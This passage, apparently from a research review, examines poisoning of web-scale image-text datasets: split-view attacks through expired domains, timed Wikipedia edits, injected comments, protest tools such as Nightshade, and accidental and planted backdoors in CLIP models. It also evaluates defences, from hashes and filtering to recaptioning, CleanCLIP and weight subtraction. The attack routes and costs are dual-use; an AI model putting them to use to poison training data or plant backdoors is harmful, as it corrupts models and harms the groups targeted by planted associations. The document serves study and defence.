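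The same model contained a second attack, on Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which blocks a picture if its CLIP embedding is too close to those of certain unsafe concepts. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe. When the filter used the poisoned CLIP model, it blocked at least nine of the ten. For each attack, all the replaced images were on domains that together cost no more than $1,000.

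The success rates are rough because they come from one model and ten pictures per attack. With six successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The filter result is more relevant here because that attack links harmless pictures to a harmful category using only captions from the web. But LAION's unsafe labels describe the images, so many of the captions may have contained no explicit words. Stable Diffusion's real filter uses an OpenAI model trained on a closed dataset, so changing LAION's images would not affect it.

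Planting a particular insult this way would be harder than planting "apple". The hate-speech detector in Birhane and colleagues' audit flagged about 1.2 million captions in LAION-400M. If these were spread evenly over its websites, the 0.05% of images that an attacker could buy for $1,000 would include only about 600 of them, and those would contain many different insults. The simulation used 1,000 captions for each target. Fewer might be enough, and some expired sites may have been full of abuse, but the attacker would still depend on captions that other people had written.

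An attacker who replaces images can't add toxic text to a dataset and can only pair its existing toxic captions with new images. That could still teach a captioning model to insult ordinary people in photographs, but the number of suitable captions limits the attack.

Image generators are a better target for this attacker. The attack that planted hateful memes under the word "cat" needed only innocent captions, and LAION's index has plenty of those. But the attack may work less well on LAION, which also has many ordinary cat pictures, because the experiment had no clean pictures to offset the memes.

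### Searches for real attacks

Split-view poisoning is not technically difficult, so someone might have tried it before researchers described it. To check, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now returned different images. They began with Conceptual Captions because they had the original pictures for comparison. Only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern. It belonged to a domain-name speculator and showed an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison, which detects any change to an image file, found two more domains, but both still had their original owners.

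They compared the original November 2021 release of LAION-400M with downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

A small attack could have gone unnoticed among so many harmless changes. The search also couldn't detect pages that were malicious when LAION first collected them, because their images would not have changed since. A large split-view attack before August 2022 is therefore unlikely, but the search doesn't rule out other kinds of poisoning.

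Training data can accidentally contain pairs that resemble an attack. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched Conceptual Captions for unusual images and found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that was enough for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. The team then used optimisation to find a small pattern that would make CLIP models identify other pictures as the cake. It worked on 92% of test images with their own model and 99% with a public model trained on a larger dataset, Conceptual 12M.

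Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned an accidental backdoor. Optimised patterns can also fool unpoisoned models, so the success rates alone don't prove that the repeated cakes were the cause. The case does show that hundreds of near-copies with one caption can stay in a widely used dataset for years. The team also found that notices reading "this image is no longer available" had replaced original pictures while the old captions stayed in the index, so split-view poisoning had happened without an attacker.

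### Integrity checks

A dataset's maintainers can protect its users by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The software that downloads the images can then discard any that don't match their hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

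The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing or a new file format. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset. For this reason, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but attackers can alter a picture to match them.

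Reviewers at the security conference that published the study objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack hashes, a standard safeguard. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Three more were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. PubFig and one other old face dataset did have hashes, but most of the popular download programs ignored them.

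A hash also can't protect against a picture that was already malicious when the maintainers hashed it. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many websites, but they leave this idea for others to develop.

### Routes that give more control

An attacker can also aim at data that a developer has yet to collect, or offer a developer something ready-made. The table compares these routes with buying expired domains:

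| Route | Controls the image? | Controls the caption? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in a published index | Yes | No | Users may already have a copy or check hashes |
| New web pages | Yes | Yes | Crawlers may miss the page, and filters may remove the pair |
| Sites that anyone can edit | Briefly | Briefly | Other users may undo the edit before a snapshot |
| Shared fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes | A developer has to choose the data |
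| Ready-made models | Yes | Yes | A developer has to choose the model |

Publishing a new page suits toxic captions best because the attacker writes both the image tag and the alt-text. But an outside attacker doesn't know whether the page will end up in the next dataset, whereas the addresses in an existing index are public.

Anyone can edit the text and pictures on sites such as Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Wikipedia makes snapshots of its pages on a regular schedule, and many language-model developers use them. If a bad edit is live when a snapshot is made, it stays in the snapshot even after someone corrects the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that well-timed edits could have gotten into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

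The researchers made no edits themselves, and they studied edits in general, not captions or pictures. They say that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker far below these figures. They recommended that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot so that it could include volunteers' later corrections. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers undo in time from about 50% to 90%.

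Shared fine-tuning data gives an attacker much more influence per pair, as *Shadowcast* showed for chat assistants. Most published attacks on image generators also target this stage, according to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025). These experiments start after the developer already has the poisoned examples, so they don't show how often developers use data from strangers without checking it.

An attacker who shares a ready-made model has already trained it, so they can use any number of toxic pairs without having to get them through a crawl or a filter. The same applies to the small plug-ins that people share to give image generators a new style or character, which *Customization under Fire* (2026) examines. The attack harms only people who download the altered model and the users of whatever they build with it.

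### How many injected captions would survive?

There are measurements of the new-page route for text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied reader comments, which let strangers add words to other people's websites. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own text, so they posted nothing online. They then processed the pages as a language-model developer would. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training set is

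$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{text is extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

The three factors were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, and their product is about 0.13%. Most of the loss comes from pages without comments. On pages with comments, about 4% of injected comments would survive. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements and concluded that this route would fail, because ads rarely put any text into the part of the page that crawlers save.

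These percentages don't carry over to image-text pairs, because comments differ from alt-text and the filters judged whole pages of writing. The same reasoning still applies, since a crawler has to save the page and the pair then has to pass every filter.

CLIP filtering, which removed about 90% of LAION's candidate pairs, would probably remove the largest share of poisoned pairs. An insult unrelated to its picture should be less likely to pass than the average caption, while an abusive caption that also describes the picture, like the one that called Eileen Collins a housewife, has a better chance. The filter therefore tends to remove the mismatched pairs that would change a model's associations most, but lets through some of the abuse that fits what the model already associates with a picture.

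Split-view poisoning avoids this obstacle because LAION calculated its similarity scores from the original pictures. A replacement picture keeps the old score even if it is unrelated to the caption. A developer who recalculated the scores after downloading would probably catch many of these pairs.

Removing duplicates, or deduplication, limits attacks that rely on repeating the same item. Carlini and colleagues' simulation used the same picture 1,000 times, so a developer who removed duplicate images after downloading would have kept one copy. Deduplication is often incomplete, as the birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions show.

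A text filter would catch many openly toxic captions but few false, polite ones. It would therefore hinder an attacker who wants to plant a slur more than one who wants a model to mistake an apple for a lamp. Developers who filter only the images would catch neither kind of caption.

Results from one dataset can't simply be applied to another. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put the same deliberately false text through copies of the filters behind three public text datasets, which kept 0.1%, 13% and 51% of it. For a closed dataset, nobody outside the company knows which filters apply, in what order or with what thresholds. AI companies also don't publish what their own crawlers collect or what they keep. Without this information, an attacker can't measure success in advance and outside researchers can't measure the risk.

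### Poisoning as protest

The clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning comes from people who object to AI companies using their work. After the release of Stable Diffusion, artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with pictures reading "NoAI", partly to spoil future training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) cites this protest as a sign that such attacks are no longer only academic. But the pictures were easy to recognise, so a developer could have removed them without much trouble.

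*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that is harder to spot. A program changes a picture almost invisibly, so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong appearance for a subject. Fewer than 100 such pictures were enough to make a version of Stable Diffusion draw one subject wrongly. The researchers offered the program to artists as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to use their work, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* site still offers it alongside Glaze, a related tool that disguises an artist's style.

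Whether Nightshade has damaged a commercial model is unknown, and the Actuaries Institute describes this kind of poisoning as untested in the real world. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures people put online or how many of those a developer collected. Shan and colleagues report that Nightshade's effects carry over well from one model to another. But in a later paper from the same university, *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues say that pictures altered for one model are likely to have little effect on others. UTSA's *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk* (2025) reports weaknesses in both Glaze and Nightshade.

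There is direct evidence for text. Zhang and colleagues read Reddit discussions to find tools that people use against AI crawlers, then searched Common Crawl for the tools' output. Some of these tools are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless series of meaningless pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three of the eight sites the team checked had such output in Common Crawl, which stored 564 different documents from them between January and June 2026. The tools' developers ran all three sites, and the only independent Poison Fountain site in the sample had no record in the archive.

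One tarpit page also reached FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls. It was one of 36 pages from that tarpit that Common Crawl had stored in those crawls. This is the strongest evidence so far that deliberately bad data can pass from a protester's website into a finished training set. A single page is unlikely to affect a model, but they did not train one to test this.

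New poisoning projects keep appearing. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface from July 2026 meant to pollute AI training text. But poisoning is still a small part of the protest against AI. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI, and only 4.6% concerned data poisoning, not counting Nightshade and similar tools for altering pictures.

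All of these projects are meant to waste a company's resources or make its models worse. None is meant to attach an insult to a person or group, and nobody seems to have documented a real attack that used toxic image-text pairs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". That judgement is partly based on work by Carlini and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

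### How developers obtain images and captions now

Model-written captions now block much of the new-page route into image generators' training data. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. For three, it contained no useful information about training data. Of the other ten, nine used images from the internet, and every one released since DALL-E 3 used a vision-language model to write captions. If an attacker posts a harmless photograph with an abusive description, a developer using this method keeps the photograph but replaces the description.

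The attacker then again controls only the images, but now has no old captions to exploit. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues found that a picture with invisible changes can still mislead the model that writes the captions. Commercial services run by Google and Microsoft gave their altered pictures the wrong description more than 73% of the time. In their tests, the false captions named ordinary things, such as a cow. A captioning model with safety training might refuse to write an insult, whatever the picture.

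Developers who still train CLIP models on alt-text are exposed to injected captions. Many also start from old indexes. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material. The new version has about 5.5 billion pairs and is still a list of links, so its images can change or disappear.

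New crawls are changing too, because many sites now block them. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. Developers can therefore collect fewer ordinary pages, while attackers will keep their own pages open. The share of hostile material in new crawls could rise even if the number of attackers stays the same.

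## How well do filtering, rewritten captions and repair work?

Developers can remove toxic pairs or rewrite their captions before training, balance the remaining data, or repair the model afterwards. These remedies all change what the model learns, while a filter on its output only hides a harmful association, which can still affect other systems that reuse the model. Nobody seems to have tried all the remedies on one model, so the evidence for each comes from separate experiments.

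### Removing toxic pairs

*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets* describes an attempt to clean the 558,000 pairs in LLaVA's pretraining set. Toxic-BERT, a text classifier, rated 892 captions toxic with more than 80% confidence. The researchers checked the images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that looks for nine kinds of unsafe content, from hate to animal cruelty. LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images, and a language model confirmed 7,111 of these after reviewing LlavaGuard's written reasons. Some pairs failed both checks, so the researchers removed a total of 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset.

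These totals imply that 472 of the 892 toxic captions were paired with flagged images. An image-only filter would have missed the other 420.

The researchers did not train a model on the cleaned data, so nobody knows whether the cleaning would make LLaVA less toxic. The effect is probably small, because the flagged captions were only 0.16% of the dataset, while the smallest share injected in the ToViLaG experiment was 1%. LLaVA's image encoder and language model were also already trained on much larger datasets, which this cleaning didn't cover.

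There is more evidence about text-only models. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which toxicity filtering reduced unsafe output but lowered benchmark scores. The experiment with 4chan text points to another possible drawback of filtering, since the model whose training data included toxic text responded better to later safety training.

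CLIP filtering also removes some explicit text, although it wasn't designed to. *Who's in and who's out?* examined the captions of about 4,000 pairs from pornographic and other NSFW websites in DataComp's pool. Of the 211 sexually explicit captions it found, 11 (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. The sample is small, and the filter may have rejected many of these captions simply because they described their pictures badly. The paper estimates that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions in the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs would still pass.

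### Who loses from filtering

The same study examined which people CLIP filtering leaves out. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers also ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 11,000 pictures that each showed one face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Among people under 20, pictures of girls and young women were more likely to pass than those of boys and young men, but above 20 the pattern reversed.

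The filter clearly favoured the largest group among languages, but not among faces. When the researchers sorted the faces by their similarity to labelled portraits, those closest to portraits of Black people passed most often, and those closest to portraits of Asian people passed least often. White faces, about two thirds of the total, had the second-lowest pass rate. English captions, the largest language group, passed 48% of the time, and captions in other Western languages generally passed more often than those in non-Western ones.

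The filter also favoured some stereotypes. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass if they mentioned a woman. A developer who uses CLIP to clean a dataset may therefore strengthen associations that were only weak in the raw data. The researchers did not establish a cause. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text, which would raise their pass rate even with an unbiased filter.

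A different objection to toxicity filters is that they delete harmless text by and about minorities. Stranisci and colleagues cite work showing that detectors misclassify slurs that queer writers have reclaimed. They also ran four common text filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs matched a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. The comparison covers only flagged sentences, so it doesn't show what share of all writing about transgender people the filters would delete.

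Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. One sentence they would have kept, though automated systems flagged it, mentions a drag queen character who seems to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera. The 88.5% probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

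Developers could replace the list of sexual words with a trained classifier that flags fewer sentences, but it might also miss real abuse. The list matched 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, while two trained classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of them. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that another system classed as toxic or as harmful to a group, though some of these may be false alarms.

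*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests that developers filter some subgroups more strictly than others to keep a dataset diverse. It warns that a model that selects its own training data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. The paper's method counters this by mixing other data back in.

The strongest argument for filtering is that keeping abusive captions can hurt a group more than losing some of its pictures. In LAION-400M, a rough word test found sexual terms in 34% of the captions containing "Desi". Deleting those pairs would remove about a third of the pictures captioned with the word, but keeping them would teach a model to link the word with sex. The argument is weaker if the filter is inaccurate, because deleting pairs with harmless captions removes pictures of the group without protecting it. Rewriting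 the captions avoids part of this dilemma because the pictures can stay.

### Rewriting the captions

Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision to write new captions for more than 16 million web images. They called the resulting dataset PixelProse. To compare the old and new captions, they ran Detoxify, the classifier that DataComp's developers had used, with a threshold of 0.2:

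| Detoxify category | Original captions flagged | New captions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any category | 0.75% | 0.13% |
| Insult | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Obscene | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Identity attack | 0.07% | 0.00% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Threat | 0.04% | 0.00% |

The overall share fell by 83%, from roughly 120,000 captions to about 21,000. All the source datasets had already gone through some filtering, so the fall might be larger for raw web data.

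Recaptioning can remove toxic text that no detector would recognise, such as the caption that called Eileen Collins a housewife. The new model never trains on the original words, so it doesn't matter whether a careless shopkeeper or an attacker wrote them, or how well an abusive caption fits its picture.

For a random selection of images in PixelProse, Singla and colleagues included the original alt-text in their instructions to Gemini. This helps Gemini use proper names, so it can write "Taj Mahal" instead of just describing a white marble building. But a false name or a hostile description in the alt-text could also influence the new caption.

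Text inside an image can also end up in the new captions, because Gemini is instructed to transcribe it. In a check of 100 captions, Gemini transcribed the text correctly for 76%. The new captions contained more phone numbers and email addresses than the originals, which suggests that Gemini copied them from the images. It might also copy the text of a hateful meme, although Gemini's safety filters would block some material.

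Recaptioning doesn't change the pictures, so developers still need to filter them. An image generator trained on a violent or degrading picture still learns to generate it, and an accurate caption may make it easier to generate with a prompt.

The new captions also carry the biases of the model that wrote them. In the VISBIAS tests, a later version of Gemini was one of the two models with the strongest biases when describing people. If a captioning model writes "nurse" mainly for women, Detoxify won't detect the bias. Web captions come from millions of people with different biases, but PixelProse repeats one model's biases across the whole dataset. The new captions average 106 words, compared with 19 for the originals, which leaves more room for biased comments on people's appearance.

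### Balancing the data and adjusting the model

Removing or rewriting captions still leaves "engineer" mostly beside pictures of men. In the retraining experiments described earlier, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to correct this by balancing the data. They distinguish representation bias, where a dataset shows one group more often than it should, from association bias, where something such as an occupation appears more often with one group than with others. They define association bias as

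$$\max_{k,r}\left|P(y_r=1\mid s_k=1)-P(y_r=1\mid s_k=0)\right|$$

where s_k records whether a pair concerns group k, and y_r whether it concerns occupation r. If 3% of the pairs with men and 1% of the pairs without men concern engineers, the gap is two percentage points. The measure takes the largest such gap. To reduce both kinds of bias, the researchers' algorithm left out about 10% of the training pairs.

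Representation bias was easy to change. The team measured how much higher a probability CLIP models gave to "man" than to "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures. The result depended heavily on the last data a model trained on, even if that data made up only a tenth of its training. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data would therefore help. Association bias depended instead on the total amount of balanced data, so such brief fine-tuning would probably not remove a learned link between a group and an insult.

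Balancing improved the models' ability to classify images but made them worse at matching images with text. Filtering the data and using a newer model design, SigLIP, removed this drawback. Balancing then raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77% to 77.5% and the success rate in one search test from 86% to 87%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still consider balancing insufficient to make the systems built on a model fair. Balancing also works only for attributes that the developer has listed, so an insult that is not on the list would keep its link to a group.

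Other methods adjust a model after training. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) tests one that acts on neurons linked to social attributes. The table shows what happened to a CLIP model as the adjustment became stronger. Accuracy is for Imagenette, an easy test with ten categories, and a lower bias score is better:

| Strength | Accuracy, image side adjusted | Bias, image side adjusted | Accuracy, text side adjusted | Bias, text side adjusted |
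|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 18.8 | 99.1% | 16.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.0% | 16.2 | 99.1% | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 14.2 | 98.5% | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 88.6% | 11.7 | 96.3% | 9.2 |
| 1.0 | 59.1% | 10.6 | 87.8% | 13.2 |

A moderate adjustment on the text side halved the bias without reducing accuracy. At higher strengths, accuracy fell and text-side bias rose again. On the image side, the adjustment that reduced bias the most lowered accuracy by 40 points. Imagenette is an easy test, so a harder one might show accuracy losses at lower strengths too. The chat assistant LLaVA showed a similar pattern. At a strength of 0.4, its bias score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 and its score on a general benchmark rose slightly, from 1,440 to 1,496. At full strength, its bias score fell to 0.41, but its benchmark score dropped to 1,152.

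### Removing planted associations

Defences against poisoning have mostly dealt with backdoors. Huang and colleagues, who discovered the repeated birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions, remove suspicious pairs before training. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data, while Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, subtract the backdoor from the model's weights. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, retrain image generators to stop adding planted details. The table gives the main results:

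| Defence | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing outliers (Huang and colleagues) | 0.01–0.1% | 67–100% | below 1% in most cases |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs (Bansal and colleagues), false captions | 0.05% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning on clean pairs (Bansal and colleagues), fitting captions | 0.05% | 83.6% | 11.1% |
| Subtracting the backdoor (Abdelraheem and colleagues), ImageNet classifier | 3% | 93.6% | 2.0% |
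| Retraining an image generator (Cai and colleagues) | 33% | 86–90% | 12–20% |

The planted labels and details were things like bananas and red ties, not insults. The results therefore show how well the defences remove backdoors in general, and we can only infer their effect on toxic captions.

Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data and use it to compute an embedding for every training image. They then compare each embedding, q, with the others in a random batch. If d_k(q) is the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, one of their scores is

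$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score well above 1 means that q lies in an emptier region than its neighbours. Training on a backdoor pulls all images with the trigger into their own region, far from the clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images seldom contains two poisoned images, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are usually clean images far away from it.

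When the model had a ResNet-50 image encoder, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time in every attack. The lowest figure was for an attack that added a patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, the figure for that attack was only 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Developers can still use ResNet-50 to find suspicious images and then train whichever encoder they prefer. Scoring Conceptual Captions takes about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the first model takes around 100 processor-hours.

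To remove the poison, the team deleted the 10% of pairs that the detector scored highest. At most 0.1% of the dataset was poisoned, so at least 99% of the deleted pairs were clean. Deleting them hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet, probably because many were useless, such as captions whose pictures had been replaced by "no longer available" notices. But ImageNet accuracy wouldn't show whether the detector removes a larger share of the pictures of rarely photographed groups.

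This detector would probably miss a toxic caption that plausibly fits an ordinary photograph. In the test where the captions fit the pictures, the pictures still had a patch that made them stand out. An unaltered portrait with an abusive caption has no such patch and may lie among thousands of similar portraits.

CleanCLIP works on a model that is already poisoned. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs barely helped, leaving the success rate of a patch attack at 99.8%. They therefore added a task in which the image encoder has to match each picture to an altered copy of itself, and the text encoder does the same with texts. The combined loss is

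$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each task. The new task requires the encoder to tell patched pictures apart, so it has to represent what they show and can't treat them all as bananas. On its own, this task cut attack success to 0.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.1% to 13.1%. Together, the two tasks kept accuracy at 18.1%.

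CleanCLIP doesn't examine captions, so it worked about as well on poisoned pictures with fitting captions as on those with false ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning, an older method that looks for poisoned pairs during training, found about 65% of the patched pictures with false captions but only three of the 1,500 with fitting ones. But CleanCLIP would probably do little about an insult linked to a whole social group. The model would recognise the group by people's faces or clothes, and representing these more faithfully need not weaken their link to the insult.

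Abdelraheem and colleagues start with a poisoned model whose weights are θ_b. They train it a little further on examples of the backdoor, which gives new weights θ_{b+t}, and treat the change as the direction in which the backdoor lies. They then move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\hat{\theta}=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

The number α sets how much to subtract. In a test on a CLIP model with 61.7% accuracy, subtraction reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 84.5% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy to 59.3%. CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate to 4.1% on the same model, but lowered accuracy to 51.4%. On a larger model, BadCLIP, an attack designed to resist such repairs, still worked 74% of the time after CleanCLIP but only 0.1% of the time after subtraction.

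Subtraction requires examples of the backdoor. To test it without knowledge of the trigger, the researchers used a program called DECREE to reconstruct one from the model. This worked for three of the attacks, sometimes with a larger loss of accuracy, but DECREE could not detect BadCLIP. Subtraction would not find toxic captions, whether or not they fitted their images. If an audit had already found a harmful association, developers could perhaps build examples of it and use them to subtract it. But the method relies on the backdoor being largely separate from the model's ordinary knowledge, and the link between a group and an insult may depend on much of what the model uses to recognise that group.

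A backdoor's trigger can also be a word. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect such triggers in text encoders without knowing the word or having the training data. The method inserts an artificial embedding into ordinary sentences and adjusts it until it produces signs of a backdoor, such as nearly identical representations for all the words in a sentence. On 3,600 models, some with backdoors and some without, its F1 score (which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that were correct) was 89.9%. It also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's official CLIP model, though nobody had deliberately planted them. The method looks for a trigger that gives any sentence the same meaning, so it would miss a slur that affects only pictures of one group. Developers would still have to remove any backdoor it finds.

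### Planted biases in image generators

Cai and colleagues tested AutoDebias on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion, each with a bias planted by the method of Naseh and colleagues. A vision-language model looks at several pictures for the same prompt and lists details that the prompt didn't ask for, along with alternatives. For a president who is always bald, the alternative is a president with hair. The program treats a detail as a bias only if it appears in at least three pictures and

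$$\frac{\text{pictures with the detail}}{\text{all pictures}}-P_{\text{expected}}>0.6$$

where P_expected is the rate one would expect without a bias. It then retrains the generator for 500 steps, using a CLIP model to reward the alternatives and penalise the planted detail.

Detection was 91.6% accurate when the program was given ten pictures. After the repair, the generator's pictures matched their prompts about as well as before and improved on an automatic measure of visual appeal. The measured drop in bias depended on which model evaluated the pictures. For planted racial biases, three models gave remaining rates of 7%, 20% and 43%. Some details often remained, including fedora hats, which still appeared in 40% to 60% of the relevant pictures.

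The threshold of 0.6 would also miss weaker attacks, since only one of the six details that Naseh and colleagues planted became more common by that much. Someone also has to try the right prompt to detect the bias, because these biases mostly appear only when a prompt contains both trigger words.

AutoDebias doesn't use the training captions, so a toxic caption would not escape it just by fitting its image. If the caption caused the generator to add a degrading detail to most pictures for some prompt, AutoDebias could detect that detail. But it can't detect an insult that affects the pictures only when a user types it.

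### Corrections while the model is in use

Some recent methods correct a model for one request at a time. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, note that correcting every request equally can damage answers that have nothing to do with people. For each query q, their program finds the best match y* and compares its similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set A of examples of social groups, such as words for different genders. It applies the correction only if

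$$S(q,y^*)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*)<0.02$$

where S is cosine similarity. A small gap suggests that membership of a group may be influencing the match. The program then takes a few training steps that favour under-represented groups, answers the query and restores the original weights.

Han and colleagues measured how unevenly the top 1,000 search results represented different groups, with 0 meaning no skew. On one set of everyday photographs, gender skew fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew hardly changed, going from 0.744 to 0.742. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, while three older methods lowered it. The program also uses a larger CLIP model to improve its matches, which could account for the accuracy gain, so the result doesn't prove that skew can be reduced without losing accuracy. The extra training steps also add computation to every query.

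The harmful association returns as soon as the program restores the weights. Anyone who uses the same CLIP model without the program gets the original behaviour.

Output filters don't alter the model even temporarily. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe: Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. They had the same problem as the training-data filters. Among sentences that at least one training filter had flagged, Llama-Guard flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. A company that uses both kinds of filter may therefore remove harmless text about the same people from both the training data and the model's answers.

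The guardrails often disagreed about what was unsafe. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-Guard agreed with them less, scoring 0.34 and 0.30, perhaps because its rules put more weight on privacy and copyright. The choice of guardrail therefore greatly affects what users see. The test used sentences from the web, so it doesn't show how often each guardrail would block a real assistant's picture descriptions.

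A guardrail can stop an assistant from printing a slur it learned from a caption, but it is less likely to stop a politely worded stereotype, such as calling a female doctor a nurse. A text guardrail may have nothing to check in an image search built on CLIP, since the search returns only photographs.
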